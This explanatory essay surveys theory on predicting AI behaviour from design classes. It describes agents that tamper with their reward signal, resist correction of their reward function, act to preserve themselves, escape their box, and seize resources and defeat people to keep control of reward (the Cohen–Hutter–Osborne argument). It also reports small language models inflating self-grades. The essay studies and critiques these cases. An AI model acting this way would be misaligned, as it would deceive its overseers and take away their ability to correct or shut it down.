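# What can be predicted about AI systems from the general kind of design they belong to

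## The claim that future AI can be studied by its kind

Some AI safety research concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers cannot test such a system or read its code, so some of them study a design class instead. A design class is a set of possible AI systems that share a general feature, such as how developers train them or how they choose between actions. Researchers assume the feature, work out what follows from it, and expect the result to hold for any later system that has it. Philosophers and computer scientists developed much of this approach between about 2008 and 2015, before the current generation of language models. They still disagree about how much it can predict.

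### The Turing objection

In 2015, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave a popular statement of the approach on his blog, Slate Star Codex. His case for taking AI risk seriously had five steps: if humanity survives long enough, people will build human-level AI; AI will then advance far beyond that level; human survival will come to depend on whether the goals of such systems agree with human ones; useful research on that problem is possible now; and so people should start now. He gave each of the first three steps a probability of more than 95%, and each of the last two only about 50%.

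His commenters mostly left the first three steps unchallenged and disputed the rest, and the discussion became a long analogy with computer hacking. Hacking is a serious problem that nobody has fully solved. But if Alan Turing had tried to solve it in 1945, he might have advised keeping the punch cards in a locked box where German spies could not read them. On this view, anyone who works on AI safety decades too early will likewise design precautions for the wrong machine.

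Alexander answered that the work at this stage is philosophical and aims to find out what general kind of problem people will face. He gave three examples. The first is reward tampering, which he and other earlier writers call "wireheading". A system that learns from a reward signal may seize control of the signal, so an AI built to cure cancer might overwrite its count of cures with the largest number its memory can hold. The second comes from Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell is reason enough to believe in God. A system that multiplies values by probabilities may obey anyone who makes a large enough promise or threat, however incredible. The third is the literal reading of orders, as when a machine told to bring peace calculates that the surest way is to kill everybody.

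From these he concluded that some basic problems affect broad categories of minds, such as "all reinforcement learners" or all minds that make decisions with formal mathematics. He wrote that he would find it "extraordinarily surprising" if future AI used neither. This answers the Turing objection as his commenters put it, because people can guard against a problem shared by all reinforcement learners without guessing the details of one machine. But it covers only two of his three examples. The third, literal reading, requires a system that takes orders in words and acts on the wording, and he granted that AI may well be clever enough to understand what people mean. He thought the people who build it would determine whether it acts on that understanding.

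He also had a reason for not waiting. In hundreds of millions of years, animals evolved no protection against heroin, because until the past century none of them could make it. A reward system that worked well enough in rats became dangerous in humans, who could. AI that learns from reward might likewise behave well at the level of a dog or a human, and fail only once it can reach its own reward mechanism. Tests on the weaker systems would not reveal the problem. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues for early theory because of the same worry that behaviour may change past some threshold of ability. It also records a complaint that is harder to dismiss than "we'll cross that bridge when we come to it", which is that nobody has described the level of capability at which some of the proposed problems would begin.

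### Exploratory engineering

A year before Alexander's post, Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014) proposed the same idea as a research method in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that AI safety engineering consisted mostly of testing and formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program), both of which require a particular existing system. They wanted a third approach that would predict the possibly hazardous behaviour of broad classes of future agents from the agents' mathematical structure. They called it "exploratory engineering", Eric Drexler's term for the study of devices that known physical law allows but nobody can build yet.

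The precedents offered for this claim come from physics and computing. Richard Feynman pointed out in 1959 that the laws of physics allow the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to be written on the head of a pin, and in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the Hebrew Bible on a smaller area. Theorists worked out what the laws of physics implied for spaceflight before Sputnik flew. From the 1980s on, quantum computing researchers found algorithms and error-correction techniques for computers they could not yet build. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do, several years before anyone worked out how to make one.

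Turing is an example for both sides of the dispute. In 1945 he would have made a poor adviser on network security. But in 1936 he had proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt, and that proof applies to machines he could not have pictured. Seventy years of engineering did not affect the proof because it assumes very little about the computer, far less than advice about punch cards does.

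The comparison with physics is weaker than it looks, because physical law binds every spacecraft, but no such law makes a future AI maximise reward. Alexander used a similar analogy, pointing out that people know the speed of light will be the main obstacle to any faster-than-light ship, and even have a speculative way round it, long before they can build anything close to one. But relativity would stop a ship of any design, whereas reward tampering threatens only systems that maximise reward. Muehlhauser and Hibbard admitted that they were stretching Drexler's term. Another of their precedents fits better. In 1973 Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the "confinement problem", the difficulty of stopping a program from leaking the data it handles. People in computer security then worked on the problem, even though his models weren't designs for a useful computer.

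The model Muehlhauser and Hibbard had in mind was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an optimal reward maximiser. AIXI considers every computable universe, gives the simpler ones more weight, revises the weights as observations come in, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It is an idealised agent, a model of a perfect chooser, and real systems may only partly share the properties researchers derive from it. The original AIXI is uncomputable, so Muehlhauser and Hibbard relied on finite variants. They conceded that some experts consider approximating AIXI an unpromising route to human-level AI. The model appealed to them because Hutter had specified it fully enough for people to prove things about it, and the proofs already included results on reward tampering.

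A program that no computer could run can still teach us what kind of work a machine has to do. The Alignment Forum's article *unbounded analysis* discusses an example from chess in detail. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the move before. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described a program that would play perfectly by searching the entire tree of legal moves. The search is far too large to carry out, but Shannon understood what kind of work a chess machine had to do, which Poe had not. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's paper, following several new ideas.

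The article also describes pitfalls. When nobody can run the code, mistakes that a crash would have exposed go unnoticed. A theorist can also simplify away the difficulty that prompted the work. In AIXI's standard specification, for example, the agent sits behind a barrier that only observations and actions can cross. According to *unbounded analysis*, no one has a full specification for an agent that can drug itself or drop an anvil on its own head, even with unlimited computing power. That matters a good deal here, because an agent that tampers with its reward is trying to alter machinery that, in a physical system, may be on its own side of the barrier.

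### Reward, policy and expected utility

Two pieces of mathematics recur in almost all of these arguments. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when it scores a higher numerical reward. Researchers describe the setting as a Markov decision process, which in the definition of *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has four parts:

- a set of states in which the environment can be;
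- a set of actions open to the agent;
- a rule that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state;
- a reward function, which returns a single number for the move from one state to the next.

At each step, the agent observes the state and acts, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that the agent uses to pick an action in each situation. For a cleaning robot, the state is the positions of the robot and the dirt, the actions are moving and sweeping, and the reward might be 1 for every step at which a sensor registers a clean floor.

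Rewards arrive over time, so there has to be some way of adding them up. The usual one, which *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) also adopts, is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Discounting gives early rewards more weight than late ones and keeps the total finite. With γ at 0.9, a robot that earns 1 at every step forever collects a discounted total of 10, while a single reward of 10 twenty steps ahead counts for about 1.2. An optimal policy maximizes the expected value of this sum.

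In the formalism, the reward function is a fixed part of the environment, but on an actual robot it consists of a sensor, some wiring and some memory, which the robot may be able to access.

RL describes how a system learns. Expected utility theory is about how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

The sum runs over all possible outcomes o. P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o given act A, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome, a number representing how strongly the agent prefers it. An expected utility maximiser picks the act with the highest total.

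The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Without it, the utility is 0 if the walker gets wet and 10 if the walker stays dry and unburdened. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, their order would be the same, but the expected utilities would be 4 and 4.4, and the walker should leave the umbrella. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their ranking, which is why a large enough utility can outweigh a very small probability, as in the Pascal example.

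The theory is an account of how an agent ought to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people don't choose this way in many real situations. Machines may not either.

### Four links

To infer a property of a real AI system from its design class, a researcher has to define the class, derive the property from the definition, show that the system is a member, and show that the property will be strong enough in that system to appear. Writers in this field often argue for the derivation at length and cover the other steps in a sentence.

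"All reinforcement learners" might mean agents that choose each action for the reward it will bring, or systems whose policy a training algorithm has shaped using reward, whatever those systems now pursue. A cleaning robot could fit only the second meaning if training had left it with just a habit of sweeping. Textbook phrasing, in which the agent "aims" to maximise reward, does not distinguish these meanings. One of Alexander's examples fits neither. He recalled hearing of an evolutionary algorithm, which he could no longer trace, that bred pieces of code and kept those with the best score, until it produced code that hacked the scoring function and set it to an absurdly high number. If the story is accurate, it illustrates the effects of selection by a score, because a process outside the programs kept the high scorers and the programs need not have learned anything from reward.

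The derivation must then include its assumptions. Tampering is a better choice for the robot than honest cleaning if covering the sensor yields at least as much reward for less effort, if the robot can discover this, and if its choices depend on the reward signal. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion no longer follows.

Alexander expected future AI to use RL or formal decision-making. That was a reasonable forecast about engineers' tools, but a shared label does not establish that a real system has the feature in the form that the derivation uses. Humans illustrate the difficulty. Alexander held that nearly all animals run on something like RL and share the flaw, and he cited patients who pressed a button thousands of times an hour to stimulate electrodes in their brains. He also asked how a person can understand all this and feel no urge to get an electrode. Muehlhauser and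 Hibbard reported that most people avoid addictive drugs because they foresee that addiction would change their motives in ways they now think bad. If so, either people do not belong to the class in the required sense, or some members of the class escape the problem.

The last link in the argument is the strength of the tendency, which can be real but too weak to notice because other tendencies outweigh it or the system never gets the chance to act on it. Alexander made this point about software in 2015, writing that the main defence against reward tampering was that most programs were not smart enough to try it. This makes the claim hard to test. If a weak system does not tamper, the theorist can reply that a stronger one would. Unless the theory gives some idea of how much stronger, no observation could count against it. The complaint that Arbital recorded about missing capability levels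 applies here.

Uncertainty also accumulates with each step of the argument. Suppose the definition is clear, and someone gives the derivation an 80% chance of being sound, membership an 80% chance if the derivation is sound, and sufficient strength an 80% chance if both hold. They should then give the conclusion only about a 51% chance.

### All, most and some

A claim about a class may concern all of its members, most of them, or at least one, and each kind of claim needs different evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research, pressed this point hardest. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, he called it a trick question to ask what AIs will do, because AIs are not a natural class. He argued that humans are a natural class because they share a brain architecture, while two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

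He supported this by counting possible minds. There are about two to the trillionth power minds whose designs could be written down in a trillion bits or less. Each one gives a claim about all such minds another chance to be false, and a claim about at least one of them another chance to be true. He thought that people who feel sure what any mind would do have usually imagined themselves in its place.

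The huge number of possible programs rules out confidence in any sweeping claim about them that has no derivation behind it. But that number shouldn't be treated as the probability that such a claim is false, because some claims do hold for every program. Turing proved, for example, that no program can decide whether every program halts. Yudkowsky's conclusion supports studying classes of design. He argued that we should ask what happens as a causal result of how a particular mind is made, because some other possible mind works differently.

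"Most" is the hardest of the three to define. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* repeats the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices and adds that people can still study properties that most designs have. If such a property is unwelcome, they can look for an unusual design that lacks it. But "most" depends on how designs are measured. A property might hold for nearly every possible program and for nothing that a company would ever train, or the reverse, since counting possible designs doesn't show which ones people will build.

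In the comments under Alexander's Slate Star Codex post, one reader asked why an AI whose only goal is to answer questions would want to escape its box. Another replied that freedom would give it more knowledge and computing power to answer with, and that it could even arrange for people to ask it easier questions. This argument applied to question-answering AIs in general. A third reader suggested a possible exception, an AI told to answer as well as it can with the resources it has now, but nobody in the exchange showed how to build a system that would follow that instruction as intended.

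Careful authors word their predictions about AI to allow for exceptions. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes a vast space of possible minds in which human minds form a tight cluster, and argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom still thought it possible to predict that an agent will pursue the goal its designers gave it, if they are competent, and that a digital copy of a human brain will inherit some human motives. He also expected "many" intelligent agents to pursue subgoals that would serve a wide range of final goals. He cited Stephen Omohundro's 2008 papers, which describe tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and so allow for exceptions that somebody has deliberately engineered.

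The features by which researchers have defined their classes run roughly from narrow to wide:

- The reward signal: agents that choose their actions so as to maximise the reward they receive.
- The training process: systems whose policy RL has shaped, whatever they have come to pursue.
- The proxy: systems that developers optimise for a measurable stand-in for what they want.
- The decision rule: agents that pick the option with the highest expected utility.
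- Goals: systems that steer towards some outcome, whatever it may be.
- Competence: systems that perform well enough on a wide enough range of tasks, however they manage it.

The more a definition assumes about a system, the more theorists can derive from it, but the more they must prove to show that a real system fits it. For example, developers know from their records whether they trained a system with RL, but to learn whether it chooses its actions to get reward, they have to find out how it makes decisions.

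## Agents that maximise a reward signal and the incentive to tamper with it

The narrowest of these classes contains agents that choose each action for the reward they expect from it. Researchers have set out in some detail the assumptions under which such agents would tamper with their reward. Much of that work starts from AIXI, the idealised agent that Muehlhauser and Hibbard had in mind.

### AIXI

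At each step, AIXI sends out an action and receives an input. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter splits that input into an ordinary observation and a reward, and the agent's task is to maximise the sum of its future rewards. AIXI represents each possible universe as a computer program that could be producing its inputs. It favours simpler universes by giving a program of length L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight.

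Suppose that only two programs still fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter has eight times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. If the shorter program would output a reward of 1 after some action and the longer a reward of 0, the agent's expected reward for that action is 8/9. If the agent takes the action and receives 0, it rules out the shorter program and assigns the longer one a probability of 1. This is a simple case of Bayes' theorem, because each program gives every input a probability of either 1 or 0.

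AIXI looks further ahead by repeating the calculation. The value of taking action a after history h is

V(h, a) = Σ P(o, r | h, a) × [r + max V(h′, a′)]

The sum runs over every possible observation o and reward r. P is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that would output o and r next. The new history h′ is h with a, o and r added, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ after h′. The calculation stops at a fixed horizon, and the agent takes the action with the highest value.

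In this formula, r is just a number in an input, and nothing refers to the job that people meant the reward to encourage. Some of the programs describe worlds in which that number comes from a sensor within the agent's reach. If the history supports those programs, AIXI will compare the reward from covering the sensor with the reward from doing the work. According to the online forum LessWrong (2020), Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

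In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau defend the use of models that no computer can run. They argue that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the best strategy, which helps in working out the theoretical limits of computable ones. If even the perfect agent tampers, more computing power would not correct the problem. A limited agent, though, may never discover the sensor or may misjudge what covering it would do. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter think it likely that practical approximations to such models are feasible, though nobody has discovered them.

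### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau extended the model so that the agent can tamper with its observations. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the inner environment. The box runs a program that transforms each observation before the agent receives it. Each action has two parts, one that acts on the inner environment and one that sets the box's program. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to give the box as high a probability as their argument needs.

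They compared four agents that choose actions as AIXI does but differ in their utility functions and in how they weight the future.

The reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Its expected average reward is at least p if it tries to use the box and at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) if it doesn't. The second expression is an upper bound because it assumes the maximum reward in any world without the box. Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 71% if r̄ is 0.6. The agent may well start at a lower p, since the assumption favours leaving the box alone.

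The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations satisfy some goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. It uses the box if faking the observations takes fewer steps than getting them without the box. If reaching the goal without the box takes ten steps and a string of four observations would satisfy it, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 2^(4 − 10), or about 1.6%. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each input it predicts correctly, so it programs the box to output a sequence it can always predict.

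Only the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box constantly. Its utility rises as it rules out possible environments, and it learns very little from inputs it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

In another variation, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always takes the same action and makes the box output zero. The reinforcement-learning agent then gets full reward for exactly as long as its code survives. Although it was not given survival as an aim, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive.

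In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau themselves called them "statements" and "arguments". The lack of complete proofs matters little for the reinforcement-learning agent, whose case needs only a few lines of algebra, but more for the knowledge-seeking agent, because Ring and Orseau concluded that this design may be the best suited to general AI. Hibbard also points out that the arguments don't depend on how AIXI assigns probabilities, so they also apply to other agents.

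### When tampering pays

The delusion box costs nothing to use. A real system would probably have to give up some reward to reach its own sensor or memory, and it might fail. An invented example shows how much this matters. A robot earns 0.6 a step for honest work and has 100 steps left. It needs 10 unpaid steps to reach a tampering device. If the device works, every remaining step pays 1. If it doesn't, the robot goes back to work at 0.6. With p as the probability that the device works, the two plans are worth:

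- honest work: 100 × 0.6 = 60
- trying the device: 90 × [p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6] = 54 + 36p

Trying the device gives a higher expected reward than honest work when p, the probability that it works, is greater than 1/6, or about 17%. With 1,000 steps left, the expected reward is 600 for honest work and 594 + 396p for trying the device, so the threshold falls to about 1.5%. The agent gives up the same amount of reward to reach the device however many steps are left, but the possible gain grows with the number of steps. With 25 steps or fewer, trying the device never gives a higher expected reward, even if it is certain to work.

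The low threshold also depends on a failed attempt losing the robot little reward. Suppose the robot's owners switch it off if it fails. Over 1,000 steps, the expected reward from trying is then only 990p, which exceeds the reward from honest work only if p is above about 61%. The threshold never falls below 60%, however much time the robot has. Two robots that both maximise reward perfectly can therefore behave in opposite ways, depending on how far ahead they plan and what happens to them if they fail.

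### Agents with no use for the box

Hibbard looked for an agent that would leave the box alone and could still pursue whatever its designers chose, since a knowledge-seeking agent pursues only knowledge. His proposal computes utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its observations and actions, and then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model. If z stands for a possible history of the world's hidden states, the utility of a history of interactions h is

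u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × U(h, z)

Hibbard took the idea from his own experience. He cared about his dogs' happiness and believed that they were resting in the kitchen, although he could neither see nor hear them. Watching a film on television would change what he observed, but not his beliefs about the dogs. Similarly, a cleaning robot built this way might assign a probability of 0.3 to the room being clean. If it tapes a picture of a clean room over its camera, its model of the world accounts for the picture being fake, so the probability stays at 0.3 and its utility does not rise.

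Hibbard supported the proposal with two worked examples and acknowledged that he had no proof for a broad class of agents. The proposal requires designers to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, in terms that will later match something in the model. He conceded that this can't work in every possible environment, but expected it to work in the physical world. The proposal also requires the agent's model to be accurate. In a later defence of the idea, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he replied that an agent with a bad model will have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

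Daniel Dewey proposed another alternative in 2011, which he called value learners. A value learner has several candidate utility functions and weights each by how probable it is, using what people say and do as evidence. For example, it might give a 70% probability to people wanting diamonds and 30% to their wanting rocks. Forging a message in praise of rocks would not change what people want, and an agent that knows it forged the message should not count it as evidence of what they want.

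Both proposals keep AIXI's method of predicting outcomes and picking the action with the highest expected value. They change only what the value depends on, so the argument for tampering no longer holds. The prediction therefore applies to agents whose utility comes from inputs they could write themselves, not to maximisers in general. The knowledge-seeking agent is an exception even among these, because it gets so little utility from inputs it writes itself.

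### Reading an incentive off a diagram

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) developed a general method for finding such features. They define an RL agent as any agent that optimises a cumulative reward signal. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes.

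A causal influence diagram can represent the agent's situation. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from one item to another means that the first may causally affect the second. Dotted arrows into a square show what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

Researchers can check whether the agent has a reason to influence an item by following the arrows forward from a decision. If no path from the decision to a reward (a diamond) passes through the item, the agent has no such reason. If a path does, the agent may have one, but an arrow means only that an effect is possible. Researchers can therefore use a diagram to rule out an incentive, but never to prove that one exists. If every path from the item to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason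 to influence the item is to get better information from it.

Designers want the cleaning robot's actions to affect its reward by changing the state of the floor. If its actions can also affect the reward by changing the program that computes it, tampering becomes possible.

Everitt and colleagues separate two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the program that computes its reward, or the human feedback that trains that program. In input tampering, the agent leaves the program unchanged but feeds it false information. Their example is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The delusion box is also input tampering. They set aside cases in which the agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without interfering with anything.

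In one example of reward function tampering, an agent on a small grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program at first mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user's square corrects the program. Two other squares let the agent change the reward for each kind of object. An optimal standard RL agent uses these squares to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, and pushes all of them into the goal area.

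One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Rewriting the function would then gain it nothing by present standards. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed this for agents that can rewrite their own code. Its effect depends on how the agent plans:

- If the agent takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later actions, it has a reason to protect the function it has. On the grid, it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks.
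- If the agent plans as though its present function will guide all its later actions, it has no reason either to protect the function or to change it. On the grid, it neither avoids the user nor alters its rewards, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

The first version removes the agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function but gives it an incentive to resist correction, which may be worse if the original function was wrong.

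Everitt and colleagues also describe agents whose actions cannot bias what they learn about the reward function. One kind treats the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants, much as Dewey's value learners do, and goes to the user as soon as possible. Another predicts what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that. Both kinds can still have a reason to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. Designers must also give the kind that learns from corrections an accurate account of how corrections relate to the user's wishes.

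One possible defence against input tampering is to make the reward depend on the agent's whole history. In principle, such a reward could be given only to an agent that has followed a correct sequence of actions, but a designer who knew the sequence could program it in directly. Hibbard's approach, which bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world, seems more practical. It works if the agent has no reason to alter its own predictive model and the reward program can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

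These results also depend on conditions, such as that the agent's reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the reward function, the agent may have a reason to change it to persuade them that the agent will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that real situations may not fully meet such conditions, and they leave turning the designs into practical, scalable algorithms to later work.

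### Six assumptions behind a catastrophic conclusion

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne reached a more alarming result in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (AI Magazine, 2022). In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* says this is because the agent would compete with people for resources, using energy they need for things like growing food.

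Cohen illustrates the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the box and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent could test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It would learn that the camera's number determines its reward, and it would then get the most reward by controlling what the camera sees.

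The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would. Cohen's reason is that many valuable tasks require a system to work out on the spot what counts as success, as players do in an unfamiliar video game. But a system trained for one narrow task may perform it well without any such reasoning.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. Cohen said that this need not be true and that he had designed an agent for which it fails. He expects ordinary progress in RL to produce agents that do plan this way, unless designers make a special effort to prevent it.
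3. The agent doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis about the box. In chess, Cohen thinks it would have such a bias, because "winning brings reward" is far simpler than a theory involving planet Earth and a computer that someone could interfere with. An agent that must understand cameras and computers anyway can represent the hypothesis about the camera at little extra cost.
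4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent could usually find a cheap experiment. This fails for an agent that cares about only its next few rewards, since even a short test would use up much of the time that matters to it.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it secure control of its reward. Cohen proposes a way to make this false, which is to seal the agent in a room with a human operator, let it act only by displaying text, and have it care only about rewards that arrive before the operator leaves.
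6. The agent can probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win. In this case its opponents are the people who want to stop it. One of the interviewers objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is very hard.

An interviewer also asked whether designers could rule out the hypothesis about the camera during training by holding up pieces of paper themselves and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the agent could still hold a slightly amended hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that marks it as false. He thought it worth investigating whether enough such changes could make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to consider.

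The interviewers also doubted that an agent would take over the world to tamper with its reward, since changing one number in the computer's memory sounds much easier. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch the agent off, so it would get perfect reward only briefly. An agent that plans far ahead would need to make sure that nobody could ever intervene. It would also have a use for almost unlimited resources, because cutting its chance of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million would still increase its expected reward.

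The same logic applies to a robot whose owners will switch it off after a failed attempt. It should try the device only when success is likely. Cohen therefore doubted that the argument holds for agents too weak to take over, so it is as hard to test on today's systems as Alexander's claim about reward tampering.

The assumptions also limit the conclusion to agents that plan far ahead in the open world and have to discover their goal as they act. The conclusion does not cover a chess program or an agent that looks ahead only an hour, although both maximise reward. All six assumptions presuppose that the agent chooses its actions to get reward, which critics dispute for systems trained with reinforcement learning.

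### Language models that graded themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) tests a simple form of reward tampering on real systems. It starts with a short proof. Suppose that a tampering action is always available and always brings the maximum reward of 1, while an honest action brings at most r, which is less than 1. Each honest step then loses the agent at least 1 − r, however heavily it discounts the future, because no later step can earn more than tampering would. If r is 0.6, the loss is at least 0.4 per honest step. The proof assumes that tampering always works and has no drawbacks, so it excludes the drawbacks that deter the robot in the invented example.

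For the experiment, they used RL to train two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

- Control: an external score for the answer determined the reward.
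- Honest: the model also graded its own answer, but the external score still determined the reward.
- Selfgrade: the model's own grade was its reward.

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same self-grading prompt, so a difference in results between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

The effect was largest for summaries. When Llama's grades set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while Llama's accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the Control condition. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting measured as the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 for summaries and about 0.20 for film reviews.

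Only part of that inflation came from the reward. In the Honest condition, where grades didn't affect the reward, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, so the link between grade and reward accounts for about 0.37. Some of the 0.55 may come from the scoring method, ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. A good summary can get a low ROUGE score if it uses different words, so a model that grades it fairly high isn't necessarily overconfident. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation in the Honest condition was near zero or negative.

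Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that models that are capable enough may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that the reward in the Selfgrade condition did not depend on the answer, so training gave the model no incentive to answer well or badly.

Africa and Ting conclude that, for models of this size, separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grade. They warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades if it inferred that they could influence, for example, whether people deploy it. They also note that they tested only two small models on three tasks, with a very simple form of tampering. Giving a grade was already part of the task, so the models did not have to discover a hidden sensor or plan a way to reach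 it. Training would have made high grades more common even in a model with no concept of reward.

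## Whether systems trained by reinforcement learning come to pursue reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne assume an agent that chooses its actions for the reward they will bring. Developers don't write that rule into a language model. They start with a neural network, which turns inputs into outputs using a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights, and they use reward to change the weights. Whether this produces the kind of agent the three describe depends on what mechanisms the weight changes create inside the network.

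### What reward does to a network

AIXI chooses each action by the reward it predicts. In the training methods called policy gradients, reward comes in only after the action. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, changes the weights θ by

Δθ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to action a in state s, r is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant that sets the size of each step. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make a more probable in s. Reward only scales this move, so a large reward changes the weights more than a small one, a reward of zero leaves them unchanged, and a negative reward makes the action less probable.

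Suppose a cleaning robot finds a sock on the floor and can either pick it up or drive past. Its network has one adjustable score for each action. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The robot happens to pick up the sock and receives a reward of 1. With α at 0.5, the update raises the score for picking up to 0.25 and lowers the other to −0.25. If each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, as is usual, the robot will pick up the next sock with a probability of about 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised that probability to about 73%.

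Only the training program calculated r, and the robot never received it as an input. After training, the developers can delete that program and the robot will still pick up socks. For tasks with many steps, r becomes the sum of the rewards that follow the action. Practical methods such as PPO add refinements, but reward plays the same role in them.

The formula shows that a network can learn from reward without representing it, but it doesn't show that the network won't represent reward. If the network calculates what the grader will accept, and this leads to actions that score higher, the update will strengthen that calculation like any other.

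### Turner's argument

The best-known case against expecting trained systems to pursue reward is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), by the AI researcher Alex Turner. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. An agent that used Ring and Orseau's delusion box would qualify. Turner argues that deep RL (RL applied to large neural networks) would probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward.

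Turner's central example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can, which triggers an update to its network. Because the network is processing information about trash at the time, the updates strengthen ways of recognising trash and dealing with it. Later the robot learns, correctly, that the button causes the updates. Turner asked why it would then seize the button, since training had never strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed. A robot that cares about trash would even have a reason to leave the button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would gradually train it to press buttons and leave trash on the floor. He thought most people avoid wireheading for a similar reason, which would answer Alexander's question about why people who understand the electrode feel no urge to get one.

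One objection is that an early agent might happen to think "putting trash away leads to reward", and that training would then strengthen the thought. Turner replied that an agent in a blue room might equally think "putting trash away leads to the wall being blue", and nobody expects training to make it value blue walls.

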